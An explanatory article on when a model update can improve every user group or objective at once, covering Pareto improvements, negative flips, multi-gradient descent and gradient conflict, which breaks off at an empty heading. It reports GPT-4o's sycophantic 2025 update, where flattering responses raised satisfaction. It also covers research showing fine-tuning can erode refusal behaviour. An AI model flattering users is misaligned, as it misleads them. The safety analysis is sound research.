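# How often a model update can improve every group or objective at once

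## What it means for an update to make nobody worse off

A model update replaces a machine-learning model with a new one. Developers may retrain the model, merge it with another, edit a few of its parameters or release a new version. An update is *Pareto-improving* if it makes at least one party better off and no party worse off. The term is named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto and comes from welfare economics, where it describes changes to the goods or opportunities people have. For a model, a *party* is anything whose gains and losses someone counts separately, such as a person, a subgroup, a task, a language or an objective like safety.

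### How a language model changes

A language model's behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides the development of such models into stages. In pre-training, developers train a model on enormous amounts of text, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In fine-tuning, they train the resulting base model further on a more specific dataset, such as radiological images. They often continue fine-tuning after release because it costs far less than repeating pre-training. A typical update therefore starts from a model that people already use and changes its weights somewhat.

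Training adjusts a model to reduce a number called the *loss*. In supervised fine-tuning, the dataset consists of prompts, each with a desired response, and *Select and Improve* (2026) gives the standard objective as maximizing the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to those responses. The loss on one example is the negative of that logarithm, so it is about 0.69 when the model gives the desired response a probability of 0.5 and about 0.11 when the probability is 0.9. Developers evaluate the model separately by scoring its answers to prompts that they kept out of training. A model can fit its training examples more closely and get no better, or get worse, on new ones.

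### The definition

Suppose there are *n* parties, and write *s*ᵢ(*M*) for the score of model *M* for party *i*, with higher scores better. Each model then has a list of *n* scores, a vector. A new model *M*′ is a weak Pareto improvement on the old model *M* if

*s*ᵢ(*M*′) ≥ *s*ᵢ(*M*) for every party *i*,

and a strict one if, in addition, *s*ᵢ(*M*′) > *s*ᵢ(*M*) for at least one party. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026) defines the two versions this way for the outcomes of games. Súkeník and Lampert (2022), in *Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning*, use the same pair for losses, where the inequalities turn round because lower is better. An update that changes no score at all passes the weak test, so "Pareto-improving" normally means the strict version. Even that is modest in one respect: a single party may gain a little while everyone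 else stays put.

In many pairs of models, neither is a Pareto improvement on the other. For example, one model might score 70 and 50 for two parties while another scores 65 and 60. Averaging the scores would rank the second model higher (62.5 against 60), but this assumes that a point for one party is worth as much as a point for the other.

The *permitted class* is the set of models that an update may reach, given the architecture, data, compute and rules. A model is *Pareto-optimal* if no Pareto-improving update exists within that class. A class usually contains many such models. Even a model that serves one party very well and all the others badly can be Pareto-optimal, if every way of helping the others makes the favoured party worse off.

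### An update that helps both groups and hurts two people

In an invented example, eight people each put ten questions to a chatbot before and after an update. The table counts the good answers.

| User | Group | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 6 | 8 |
| 2 | A | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | A | 7 | 8 |
| 4 | A | 6 | 5 |
| 5 | B | 4 | 6 |
| 6 | B | 5 | 6 |
| 7 | B | 3 | 5 |
| 8 | B | 8 | 7 |

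The overall average rises from 5.5 to 6.5. Group A's average rises from 6 to 7 and group B's from 5 to 6, so the update is a Pareto improvement if the developer treats the groups as the parties. It is not one if the users are the parties, because users 4 and 8 each lose a good answer. If users 4 and 8 are also the only two who write in Welsh, a developer who reports the same data by language will find that the average for Welsh fell from 7 to 6.

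The users' totals also don't show losses on individual questions. User 1 may have gained three good answers and lost one. Over all eighty questions, the update might fix fourteen answers and break six, which is also a net gain of eight.

This happens in practice, and on a larger scale. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents that improve by editing a written document of skills while the underlying model stays fixed. The usual rule keeps any edit that raises the average score on a validation set, so an edit passes if it fixes one more question than it breaks, however many it breaks. Across five benchmarks, accepted edits broke between 2.5% and 42.8% of the questions the agent had already been getting right, compared with about 14% (six out of 44) for the invented update. A question broken this way is usually called a *negative flip*.

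### Four choices behind every answer

Dividing the parties more finely can make the test harder to pass but never easier. If no user loses, the average over a fixed group of those users can't fall, but some users can lose without the average falling, as the example shows. If the division is very fine, the requirement may become too strict to meet. *Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) points out that a fine-tuned model can satisfy a safety requirement on average and still violate it badly on rare or difficult inputs. The paper therefore imposes the requirement on every input separately. It also adds a mechanism that loosens the requirement for particular inputs, with a penalty for doing so, because outliers and conflicts with the main task can make the full set of requirements overly restrictive.

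Whether two objectives conflict can depend on how performance is measured. In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) trained models to translate from English into French and Romanian, with about 41 million French examples and 610,000 Romanian ones, and varied how often each language came up in training. Models with lower training loss in one language had higher training loss in the other. On test sentences, however, a mix of roughly 30 to 70 between the languages gave the best result in both. Replacing any of the other models with that one would therefore be a Pareto improvement on the test measure, while no replacement among these models would be one on training loss.

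User satisfaction is also a separate measure. After a 2025 update made its GPT-4o model sycophantic, OpenAI reported that its offline evaluations had generally looked good and that the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. It added that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses. An update can therefore raise satisfaction scores through the same behaviour that makes the model worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a more general "evaluation gap", meaning that test results before deployment do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be afterwards.

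The model now in use is the natural candidate for the baseline. *Loss-Aversively Fair Classification* (Ali, Zafar and colleagues, 2019) gives a psychological reason for this choice. People judge a new decision system by how their own outcomes change, and they feel a loss more than an equal gain. Under the paper's rule, each group's rate of good outcomes, such as loans granted, must be at least what it was under the existing classifier. In one synthetic test, a classifier trained to equalise acceptance rates moved two groups from 31% and 72% to 51% and 52%. The new rates are far more equal, but the classifier fails the rule because the second group's rate fell.

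After several updates, "the old model" could mean the current version or any earlier one. If scores are exact and no loss is allowed, a series of updates that each make nobody worse off also makes nobody worse off overall. But real tests are noisy, so practical rules tolerate small losses, which add up. *TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) analyses systems that repeatedly revise their own prompts or other instructions, with a check on every category of task. It proves that if the check compares each revision only with the current version, a category can lose the full tolerance at every accepted step. With a tolerance of five points on a 100-point scale, a category could lose forty points over eight revisions that each pass the check.

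In simulations with strong conflict between categories, this check let some category fall more than 20 points below its starting level in 20% to 58% of runs. Checking against the starting version instead cut that to under 1%. But the starting version is a lenient baseline for a category that has since improved, and in up to 66% of runs some category fell more than 20 points below the best level it had reached.

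Whether there is any conflict at all can depend on which new models are permitted. Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth (2022), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties*, consider the *Bayes-optimal* model, which gives every possible input the prediction with the lowest expected loss and so has the lowest possible loss on every subgroup. If a model may treat each input separately, improving the prediction for one input doesn't worsen the prediction for any other. So when the permitted class contains every possible function, any model that falls short of the optimum on some group has a Pareto-improving update.

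Trade-offs between groups of inputs arise when the class is smaller than that, as it always is in practice. Model size affects these trade-offs. When Xin and colleagues made a translation model two to four times deeper, the whole trade-off curve between French and Chinese improved for both languages.

Making a model larger does not resolve every conflict. The subgroups in the bias-bounty result are sets of inputs, and two people who type the same words give the model the same input. If they want different answers, no model can give both of them the answer they want unless it also has information about who is asking.

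### Better than before, or better than alone

Much research on shared training uses a different baseline, a model trained on only one task. A task shows *negative transfer* if a model performs worse on it when trained on other tasks as well than when trained on that task alone. Similarly, *Advancing subgroup fairness via sleeping experts* (2019) calls a prediction rule unfair to a subgroup if another rule in the permitted family does significantly better on that subgroup. If no such rule exists, the group has no reason to leave and, for example, set up a lending agency for its own members.

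Comparing a shared model with a separately trained one can give the opposite result from comparing it with its previous version. Suppose a model trained only on Finnish would score 70 on Finnish. An update that raises the shared model's score from 60 to 65 leaves Finnish speakers better off than before, but worse off than they would be with the separate model. An update that lowers the score from 75 to 72 still beats the separate model, but Finnish speakers have lost three points. Measurements of negative transfer are evidence about whether a party would do better outside the shared model. They bear on the next update only indirectly, by showing where the parties' interests conflict.

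### Existing, being found and being verified

A Pareto-improving update may exist without anyone finding it. The bias-bounty procedure invites outsiders to submit a group that the current model serves badly, together with a model that does better on it. The procedure stops when the model is Bayes-optimal or when participants can't find more improvements, and they can't tell which has happened. Ordinary training is also a limited search. It follows the slope of a training loss, often a weighted sum of the parties' losses, for a finite number of steps, and it can miss a *common descent direction*, a small change to the parameters that lowers every party's loss.

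An update can also look like an improvement on the training data without being one on new data. Súkeník and Lampert show that, with enough data, every truly Pareto-optimal model has a near-equivalent among the models that look Pareto-optimal on the training set. But some models that look Pareto-optimal there have no near-equivalent among the truly Pareto-optimal ones. In their example, the labels are coin flips, the two objectives are accuracy and simplicity, and a more complicated classifier always fits the training data a little better. On new data, every classifier is right half the time, so the only Pareto-optimal ones are the two simplest, each of which gives the same answer for every input.

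Verification is a third problem, and it can fail even when the other two are solved. Someone has to score the old and new models for every party on enough fresh data to tell a small loss from noise. Hamm and Zhang simulated a rule that accepted an edit only with a worst-case statistical guarantee. With 100 test items per category, the rule accepted one edit in 18,000 runs. With 20,000 items per category, and a check of every category against its starting level, it recovered 77% to 86% of the gain available with perfect measurement, depending on how strongly the categories conflicted. The edits came from the same source in both cases. The guarantee is deliberately pessimistic, and less cautious margins needed far fewer items, so the result with 100 items is close to a worst case.

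### Why the frequency matters, and why it is not one number

A *unanimity rule* accepts a change only if no party objects. If each party objects exactly when it would lose, the rule accepts only weak Pareto improvements. The Kaldor–Hicks criterion from economics is looser and accepts a change if the winners could compensate the losers, even if they don't. Accepting every update that raises the average score is closer to the Kaldor–Hicks criterion than to a unanimity rule.

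Requiring unanimity gives every party a veto over updates. This blocks little progress if Pareto-improving updates are common, but if they are very rare, it prevents nearly all updates and preserves the advantage of whoever the old version happened to favour. The number of parties strongly affects how rare such updates are. Suppose each party had a 90% chance of being unharmed by an update, independently of the others. With ten parties, about 35% of updates would harm nobody; with a hundred, about one in 38,000 would. Real parties' gains and losses are correlated, which can raise those odds a lot, and how correlated they are is largely an empirical question.

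A low pass rate need not mean slow progress, however. In an experiment with a real language model, Hamm and Zhang chose six kinds of reasoning task that conflicted strongly. Of 100 proposed prompts, 66 raised the average while lowering some category by more than five points. In runs of 50 attempts, a rule that rejected any prompt that put a category more than about five points below its starting score still gained 38 points, compared with 44 for accepting anything that raised the average. That rule is milder than unanimity because it allows small losses. Still, a developer who can keep proposing changes needs only an occasional acceptable one and can discard the rest.

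The 66 in 100 is an example of how narrowly a percentage in this area can apply. It describes rewrites by one small model, on six tasks chosen for conflict, with a tolerance of five points. The figure depends on the parties, the measure, the baseline and the permitted class. Even with all four fixed, "how often" needs a population of updates to count over. That population could be random changes to the weights, fine-tuning runs, or the candidates a company ships after discarding the failures, and there is no reason to expect the same share of improving updates in each.

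## When a small change can lower every loss at once

The easiest updates to analyse are very small changes to the weights. For these, calculus shows whether every party can gain, at least if each party's score is its training loss. (Whether a lower training loss makes a better model is a separate matter.)

The *gradient* of a loss, *g*, is a list of numbers, one per parameter, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. A direction of change, *d*, also has one entry per parameter, and the dot product *g*·*d* is the sum of the products of matching entries. A small step of size η in direction *d* changes the loss by about η(*g*·*d*), so the loss falls if the dot product is negative. The loss falls fastest when the step goes directly against the gradient, which is roughly what ordinary training does at every step.

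Suppose a model has two parameters and serves two parties, whose losses have the gradients *g*₁ = (1, 0) and *g*₂ = (−1.8, 2.4). These gradients are about 127 degrees apart. Two gradients more than 90 degrees apart are in *gradient conflict*, which means that a small step against either one raises the other party's loss. A small training step on the average of the two losses also raises loss 1, because *g*₂ is three times as long as *g*₁ and dominates the average gradient, (−0.4, 1.2). But lowering both parameters by the same small amount reduces both losses, loss 1 by about that amount and loss 2 by about 0.6 times as much.

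### The theorem of the alternative

In 1873 the German mathematician Paul Gordan proved a theorem that settles when such a direction exists. For any gradients *g*₁, …, *g*ₖ, exactly one of these statements is true:

- Some direction *d* has *g*ᵢ·*d* < 0 for every party *i*, so a small enough step along it lowers every loss.
- Some weights λ₁, …, λₖ, none negative and adding up to 1, give λ₁*g*₁ + … + λₖ*g*ₖ = 0.

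Sampaio (2025), in *Complexity Bounds for Smooth Multiobjective Optimization*, uses the theorem to define a *Pareto-stationary point* in two equivalent ways, as a setting of the parameters with no common descent direction or as one where some weighted average of the gradients is zero. A common descent direction and a zero weighted average can't exist at the same point. If *d* is a common descent direction, its dot product with each gradient is negative, so its dot product with any weighted average of the gradients is also negative, and that average can't be zero. A construction given below proves the harder half, that one of the two always exists.

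Two parties have a common descent direction, which lowers both losses, unless their gradients point in exactly opposite directions or one gradient is zero. Gradients 127 degrees apart, or even 179, still leave such a direction. Three parties can lack one even when no two of their gradients are opposed. For example, three gradients of equal length that lie in one plane, 120 degrees apart, add up to zero. A small change could then lower any two of the losses, but only by raising the third. So checking gradients in pairs isn't enough to tell whether three or more losses can all fall together.

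### The shortest vector

The *convex hull* of a set of gradients is the set of all their weighted averages. For two gradients, it is the line segment between their tips, and for three it is usually a triangle. Let *v* be the shortest vector in the hull. If *v* is zero, the model is at a Pareto-stationary point. Otherwise, a small enough step in the direction opposite *v* lowers every loss.

Chen (2026), in *Improved Convergence Rates for Stochastic Multi-Gradient Descent which Close the Gap*, gives a short geometric proof, which can be written out as follows. Start at *v* and move a small fraction *t* of the way towards any one gradient *g*ᵢ. The new point is still in the hull, so it can't be shorter than *v*. Its squared length is

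|*v*|² + 2*t* *v*·(*g*ᵢ − *v*) + *t*²|*g*ᵢ − *v*|².

For very small *t* the last term is negligible, so the middle term can't be negative. Rearranging gives

*g*ᵢ·*v* ≥ |*v*|² for every party *i*.

A small step of size η against *v* therefore lowers every loss by at least about η|*v*|². This also completes the proof of Gordan's theorem, since either *v* is zero or −*v* is a common descent direction.

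Chen traces the idea back to work from 1980. Désidéri (2012), in *Multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) for multiobjective optimization*, used it to build a training procedure that repeatedly steps along this kind of direction, and proved that the procedure converges to a Pareto-stationary point. Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, adapted the procedure to neural networks and tried it on 2 to 40 tasks. Finding *v* takes little computation even for a huge model, because the search is over one weight per party and needs only the dot products between pairs of gradients. Most of the computation goes into finding a separate gradient for every party.

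For two parties there is a formula for the weight on *g*₁:

λ = (*g*₂ − *g*₁)·*g*₂ / |*g*₂ − *g*₁|², with anything below 0 or above 1 cut off there.

In the example, this is 10.8 / 13.6, or about 0.794, so *v* is about (0.42, 0.49). The table shows how much each loss changes per unit of distance for four ways of moving.

| Direction of the step | Loss 1 | Loss 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Against *g*₁ | −1.00 | +1.80 |
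| Against *g*₂ | +0.60 | −3.00 |
| Against the plain average | +0.32 | −2.85 |
| Against the shortest vector | −0.65 | −0.65 |

The two losses fall at the same rate in the last row because, as *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves, the rates become equal for very small steps among all parties whose weight is strictly between 0 and 1. No other direction makes the slowest-falling loss fall faster. The average of the losses with weights λ has gradient *v*, so it can't fall faster than |*v*| per unit of distance, and the slowest-falling loss can't fall faster than the average. The length of *v* is thus the best rate that can be guaranteed for every party. In the example, this guarantee slows the improvement for party 2, whose loss could fall more than four times as fast if party 1 didn't matter.

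Rescaling a loss also changes the direction. Multiplying loss 2 by ten raises the weight on *g*₁ to 0.98 and moves *v* to about (0.61, 0.49). *Exploring the Potential of Multi-objective Optimization for Single-task Model Learning* (2026) points out that rescaling losses can change the path a method takes, but not which points are Pareto-stationary. Li and colleagues consider this sensitivity to scale a drawback when aligning language models, because the smallest gradient has the most influence and may belong to an objective that needs little further training.

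### How long a step can be

Gradients change as the parameters move, so a direction that lowers every loss at first may stop doing so further along. A loss has smoothness *L* if its gradient changes by at most *L* times the distance moved. If this holds for every party's loss, the new loss of party *i* after a step of size η against *v* is at most

old loss − η(*g*ᵢ·*v*) + ½*L*η²|*v*|² ≤ old loss − η(1 − ½*L*η)|*v*|².

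The last bracket is positive whenever η is between 0 and 2/*L*, so any such step lowers every loss. *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (Hoang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves this bound for a version of the algorithm used to fine-tune language models. The guaranteed decrease is greatest at η = 1/*L*, where it is |*v*|²/(2*L*). If *L* is 10 in the two-parameter example, a step of 0.1 lowers each loss by at least 0.021.

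To save memory, Hoang and colleagues compute a separate shortest vector for each block of parameters and join them. If the joined vector isn't zero, moving against it still lowers every loss. But it can be zero even when a common descent direction exists. Suppose each parameter in the example were its own block. The first parameter's gradients are 1 and −1.8, which can be weighted to average zero. The second's are 0 and 2.4, and their shortest weighted average is also zero. The method would stop where the full calculation finds a step that helps both parties. The paper's blocks are far larger, 500 million parameters by default, so the example shows that the shortcut can miss such a step, but not how often it does.

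### Why large models seem to have room for everyone

Gradients are less likely to cancel when there are more parameters. In 1962 the mathematician James Wendel worked out the exact chance for random vectors. Suppose *k* gradients in *n* dimensions are independent of one another, and each is as likely to point one way as the opposite way. Suppose too that no *n* of them are linearly dependent, meaning that none of those *n* is a combination of the others. The chance that all *k* share a half-space, and hence have a common descent direction, is

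*P*(*n*, *k*) = [C(*k*−1, 0) + C(*k*−1, 1) + … + C(*k*−1, *n*−1)] / 2ᵏ⁻¹,

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. *Another look at threshold phenomena for random cones* (2021) puts this in terms of coins: it is the chance of at most *n* − 1 heads in *k* − 1 fair tosses. If *k* is no larger than *n*, there aren't enough tosses to exceed the limit, so a common direction is certain. If *k* = 2*n*, there are 2*n* − 1 tosses, and getting at most *n* − 1 heads is exactly as likely as getting at most *n* − 1 tails. The chance is one half.

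The lengths of the gradients don't matter, and neither does their distribution beyond the symmetry. For example, suppose three gradients lie along different fixed lines through the origin of a plane, and each is equally likely to point either way. Six of the eight combinations fit in a half-plane however the lines are arranged, so the chance that a small change can lower all three losses is 3/4. *Absorption Probabilities for Random Convex Hulls* (2026) proves more generally that the number of sign combinations that put all the vectors in one half-space is the same for almost every set of vectors.

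With ten parameters, the chance is 91% for 15 parties, 50% for 20 and 3% for 30. The drop is relatively sharper in larger models. With a thousand parameters, the chance is about 99% for 1,900 parties and 1.5% for 2,100. *On the probability that convex hull of random points contains the origin* (2023) shows that, for *k* parties and *n* parameters, the drop occurs in a band around *k* = 2*n* whose width grows only like the square root of *n*. In a model with eight billion parameters and random gradients, a common descent direction would be certain to exist for eight billion parties and would have a 50% chance of existing for sixteen billion, about twice the world's population. If gradients were random, then, a few dozen languages or a million users should never prevent an update that improves the model for all of them.

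When *k* ≤ *n*, a common descent direction is certain if the gradients are linearly independent, whether or not they are random. No weighted sum of such gradients is zero unless every weight is zero, so Gordan's theorem guarantees the direction exists. Désidéri's original setting likewise had no more objectives than variables.

Even if the gradients are random, *n* counts only the parameters the update may change. A developer who merges existing models by adjusting ten mixing weights has *n* = 10, and thirty parties would then have only a 3% chance that some small change helps them all. The gain may also be tiny, because random gradients in a very large model are nearly perpendicular to one another. If *k* gradients have equal length and are exactly perpendicular, the shortest vector *v* gives each a weight of 1/*k*, and |*v*|² is 1/*k* of a single gradient's squared length. Each party's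 guaranteed gain is then 1/*k* of what it would get from a step taken for it alone, which is an eighth for eight languages and a millionth for a million users.

### Why real gradients cancel

The larger problem is that a trained model is not at a random point. Training on a weighted sum of the parties' losses stops making progress where the gradient of that sum is zero. This is the second case of Gordan's theorem, with the training weights (rescaled to add up to 1) as the λs. At such a point, those parties have no common descent direction, however many parameters the model has. Training usually ends earlier, so the weighted gradients will only nearly cancel. If the parties' data played no part in training, nothing has pushed their gradients into balance, and there may be plenty of room to help them all.

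Two groups can also want opposite things. Suppose a model answers a prompt with yes or no and gives yes the probability *p*. Group A wants yes, so its loss is −log *p*. Group B wants no, so its loss is −log(1 − *p*). Every parameter affects these losses only through *p*. If *h* is the gradient of *p*, then A's gradient is −*h*/*p* and B's is *h*/(1 − *p*). Averaging them with weights *p* and 1 − *p* gives zero. The gradients point in exactly opposite directions however many parameters the model has, so Wendel's assumption of independence fails completely. For example, moving *p* from 0.7 to 0.6 lowers B's loss from 1.20 to 0.92 and raises A's from 0.36 to 0.51.

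A language model can usually give more than two answers, so an update can sometimes lower both groups' losses by taking probability from answers that neither group wants. Suppose the model gives 50% to A's preferred answer, 30% to B's and 20% to answers neither group wants. Moving that 20% to the two preferred answers, in proportion to their current probabilities, raises them to 62.5% and 37.5% and lowers both losses by 0.22. When only 1% is left on unwanted answers, the same change lowers each loss by just 0.01.

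Groups that disagree about some prompts usually agree about many others. Let A's gradient be *c* + *e* and B's be *c* − *e*, where *c* comes from the prompts they agree on and *e* from the disputed ones, and assume for simplicity that *c* and *e* are perpendicular. The shortest weighted average of the two gradients is then *c*, so both groups can gain as long as *c* isn't zero. But training on the shared prompts shrinks *c* and leaves *e* unchanged. If *e* has length 1 and *c* shrinks from 3 to 0.1, the angle between the groups' gradients grows from 37 degrees to 169, and the guaranteed gain from one step falls by a factor of 900, even though the groups' preferences haven't changed. So gradient conflict, which Hoang and colleagues observed between languages during fine-tuning, may partly reflect how much the model has already learned from the prompts the groups agree on.

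### How the gain shrinks

Each step of the algorithm lowers every loss by at least a fixed multiple of |*v*|², so if *v* is a tenth as long, the guaranteed gain is a hundredth as large. Losses can't fall forever, so the squared lengths must add up to a finite total. Hoang and colleagues use this to prove that the length goes to zero. Sampaio shows that, for methods that rely on gradients, the number of steps needed to bring |*v*| below a target ε grows like 1/ε² in the worst case. Halving the target can therefore take four times as many steps.

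The guaranteed gain is a lower limit, and the true gain may be larger. If the losses are convex, there is also an upper limit. A convex loss is bowl-shaped and never falls below the straight line that its gradient predicts, so the party that gains least can't gain more than |*v*| times the distance moved, whatever the direction or distance. Near a Pareto-stationary point in a convex problem, |*v*| is small, so substantial gains for everyone would need a very long move, if any exist.

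Noise adds to the problem, because developers estimate gradients from small batches of examples. The inequality above guarantees that the computed direction lowers a party's loss, for a small enough step, only if the error in that party's gradient is smaller than the length of the computed *v*. The typical error shrinks with the square root of the batch size, so a vector half as long needs about four times as many examples to be equally reliable. With a fixed batch size, the error eventually exceeds the length of *v*, and a step meant to lower every loss may raise one of them. The version of the algorithm that Chen analyses uses larger and larger batches as training goes on.

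### When a model can fit all its training data

If some setting of the parameters gives every training example its lowest possible loss, that setting is best for every party at once, just as the Bayes-optimal model is on new data. Updating to it is therefore a Pareto improvement on the training data for any model that does worse for some party.

It is at least plausible that a small change can lower every loss at once when a large model is fine-tuned on a small dataset. Hoang and colleagues used 1,630 examples in each of eight languages, about 13,000 in all, so a model with eight billion parameters has roughly 600,000 parameters per example. But even a large model can't fully fit contradictory examples, such as the same prompt answered "yes" in one and "no" in another.

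If the data are consistent and the gradients of the individual examples are linearly independent, conflict between the parties can't rule out a common descent direction. A weighted average of the parties' gradients can then be zero only if some party's gradient is zero, which means that all its examples have zero gradients. This never happens with the log loss used for language models, because the probability of the desired response never reaches 1. A small change can therefore still lower every loss in principle, although progress becomes very slow in practice.

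Requiring a common descent direction can also rule out Pareto-improving updates, which help at least one party and harm none. Suppose party 1's loss has reached its minimum, so *g*₁ = 0. Giving party 1 all the weight makes *v* zero, and the algorithm stops, however much party 2 could still gain. *Effective Front-Descent Algorithms with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) notes that directions which lower some of the losses may still exist at a Pareto-stationary point, and some of these may raise none of the others. For example, if loss 1 doesn't depend on a particular parameter, a developer can adjust that parameter to lower party 2's loss without changing party 1's. A model with far more parameters than training examples may have many such directions, and a search that requires every loss to fall would miss them.

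### Stationary but not optimal

For convex losses, Sampaio proves that a model is Pareto-stationary exactly when no other model is strictly better for every party. Neural networks don't have convex losses. For them, a model is still Pareto-stationary if no other model is strictly better for every party, but it can also be Pareto-stationary when such a model exists.

An example with one parameter, *x*, shows that a distant point can lower both losses even when no small change does. Let loss 1 be the smaller of (*x* + 1)² and (*x* − 10)², and let loss 2 be the smaller of (*x* − 1)² and (*x* − 10)². At *x* = 0 both losses equal 1, and their slopes are 2 and −2, so any small change raises one of them. At *x* = 10 both losses are zero. Between these points, loss 1 rises to about 30 and loss 2 to about 20, so a developer who takes small steps and never lets a loss rise will stay at *x* = 0. A developer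 who retrains from a different starting point might reach *x* = 10. A real network has billions of other directions, and a path through them could avoid such a rise, but the gradients at the current point aren't enough to determine whether one does.

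## Why a shared direction may not give a better model

A common descent direction guarantees only that a small enough step lowers every party's training loss. A fine-tuning run takes hundreds or thousands of steps, and the developer chooses the step size largely for speed. Users then judge the finished model on prompts that were not in the training data. Following a shared direction can therefore still produce a model that is worse for some parties.

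### Steps of a realistic size

Some methods combine the parties' gradients into a direction that conflicts with none of them, but the optimizer usually changes that direction before updating the model. Most developers use an optimizer such as Adam, which changes the direction in two ways. It averages the current gradient with those of earlier steps (momentum), then divides each parameter's entry by the typical recent size of that entry (rescaling). *Exploring the Potential of Multi-objective Optimization for Single-task Model Learning* notes that, for one such method, the guarantee of no conflict holds only before the optimizer applies momentum or rescaling.

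In the two-parameter example above, the shortest vector was about (0.42, 0.49), and a small step against it lowered both losses equally. If the optimizer doubles the first entry and leaves the second unchanged, a step of size η lowers loss 1 by about 0.85η but raises loss 2 by 0.34η. *Cautious Conflict-Free Inverse Gradient Methods* (2026) simulates a related problem, an optimizer whose output lags behind the current gradients. The chance that the output still agrees with every task's gradient falls quickly with more tasks, stronger conflict, a longer lag or fewer parameters. The simulation omits rescaling, so it covers only part of what Adam does.

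Noise can make a step harmful even when the parties have no conflict at all. Li, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *PiKE*, give an example with two parameters and two tasks. Each task's loss is half the square of its own parameter, so the gradients are always perpendicular and setting both parameters to zero is best for both tasks. But training sees only noisy estimates of the gradients. If both parameters equal θ, the noise on one example has variance σ², and a batch of *b* examples is split equally between the tasks, a step of size η changes each task's loss on average by

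−½(η − η²/4)θ² + ½η²σ²/*b*.

The first term is the progress and the second is the damage from noise. With η = 0.5, σ = 1 and *b* = 100, the damage exceeds the progress once θ falls below about 0.076. Below that value, the average step makes the model worse at both tasks, although a model that is better at both still exists.

Real gradient estimates are noisy too. For 100 tasks that combine images and text, *Decentralized Instruction Tuning* (2026) compares gradients estimated from 200 examples with those estimated from 1,000. The average cosine similarity between the two estimates was 0.847, which corresponds to an angle of about 32 degrees. If two tasks' true gradients are nearly perpendicular, errors of this size can make them seem to conflict (point more than 90 degrees apart) in one batch and agree in the next.

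### How training can bend towards harm

Suppose a behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, depends strongly on a few directions in parameter space and hardly at all on the others. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that fine-tuning on an unrelated task can change the behaviour even if the task's gradient starts out almost perpendicular to those directions, as one might expect in a model with billions of parameters. The gradient turns as the parameters move, and it can turn towards the sensitive directions.

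An example with two parameters, *x* and *y*, shows how training on a new task can damage an existing behaviour even when the first step doesn't. Let the new task's loss be −*x* − *cxy*, where *c* is a positive constant, and let the behaviour's loss be ½λ*y*², where λ measures how sensitive the behaviour is to changes in *y*. Training starts with both parameters at zero. The new task's gradient there is (−1, 0), so the first small step changes only *x* and doesn't affect the behaviour. But once *x* is positive, raising *y* also lowers the new task's loss, so training starts to raise *y*. After a short time *t* of training in very small steps, *x* is about *t* and *y* is about ½*ct*². The behaviour's loss is then about λ*c*²*t*⁴/8, so doubling the training time makes it about sixteen times as large.

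A check for gradient conflict would detect nothing at the start, because the behaviour's gradient is zero there, but repeating the check at every step would detect the conflict as soon as *y* began to move. The developer could make a Pareto-improving update at any point by raising *x* and holding *y* at zero, but ordinary training does not make that update.

Springer and colleagues prove that, early in training, the damage grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time if three conditions hold. The behaviour must depend on a few sharply curved directions, the new task's gradient must start almost perpendicular to them, and the gradient must then turn towards them at some minimum rate. The damage they call "structurally inevitable" is inevitable only if the third condition holds, and the theorem doesn't show how often it does.

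Their experiments don't show this either. They measured how far finished updates had moved two small language models along the sensitive directions. When fine-tuning could change all the weights, this measure mostly separated the more harmful training sets from the less harmful ones. It didn't for LoRA, which trains only a small addition to the weights. They did not measure the turning itself, because that would have taken too much computation. The results therefore support the claim that movement along these directions does harm, at least in full fine-tuning, but not the claim that curvature causes the movement.

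### How often gradients conflict

In *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale*, Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi (2023) counted conflicting pairs of gradients during training on three image collections and found conflicts in all of them. CelebA has celebrity photographs labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the person wears glasses. DomainNet has 345 kinds of object in six styles, from photographs to quick doodles. Taskonomy has indoor scenes, with tasks such as estimating depth. In the CelebA runs, conflicts often became more common towards the end of training, while the loss was still falling. One would expect this if training first uses up the improvements that the tasks share.

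The conflict rate also depended on how the developer trained the model. On Taskonomy, changing the learning rate (the size of the steps) produced about 27 times as much variance in the conflict rate as changing the model's width. On DomainNet, it produced nearly six times as much. Comparing conflict rates from different studies can therefore be misleading if the models were trained differently.

Language models seem to have fewer gradient conflicts in pre-training. Li, Deng and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model on text in six languages. The languages' gradients were well aligned at first and became less so, but the cosine between any two seldom fell below −0.1. In a somewhat smaller model trained on six kinds of English text, the cosines were mostly positive.

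Six languages must share a descent direction whenever no cosine between their gradients is below −0.1. If every gradient is rescaled to length 1, the dot product of each with their sum is at least 1 − 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, so a small step against the sum lowers all six losses. During most of that pre-training run, some small change would therefore have lowered the training loss in every language.

Results from fine-tuning are more mixed. Hoang and colleagues measured conflict among eight languages and found that the cosines often became negative in Llama 3 8B. In Qwen3 8B, which was already better at these languages, they stayed positive on average, with occasional sharp conflicts. For different phrasings of the same task, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) finds consistently positive and fairly high cosines.

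*SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) offers a possible reason why the gradients of different tasks agree in supervised fine-tuning. If the gradients of all examples share one dominant component, averaging preserves it, and even very different tasks have gradients with a positive cosine similarity. Yet the paper describes tasks as conflicting under supervised fine-tuning, as its title indicates, so agreement between gradients evidently isn't enough to prevent interference.

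### Conflict and performance on new data

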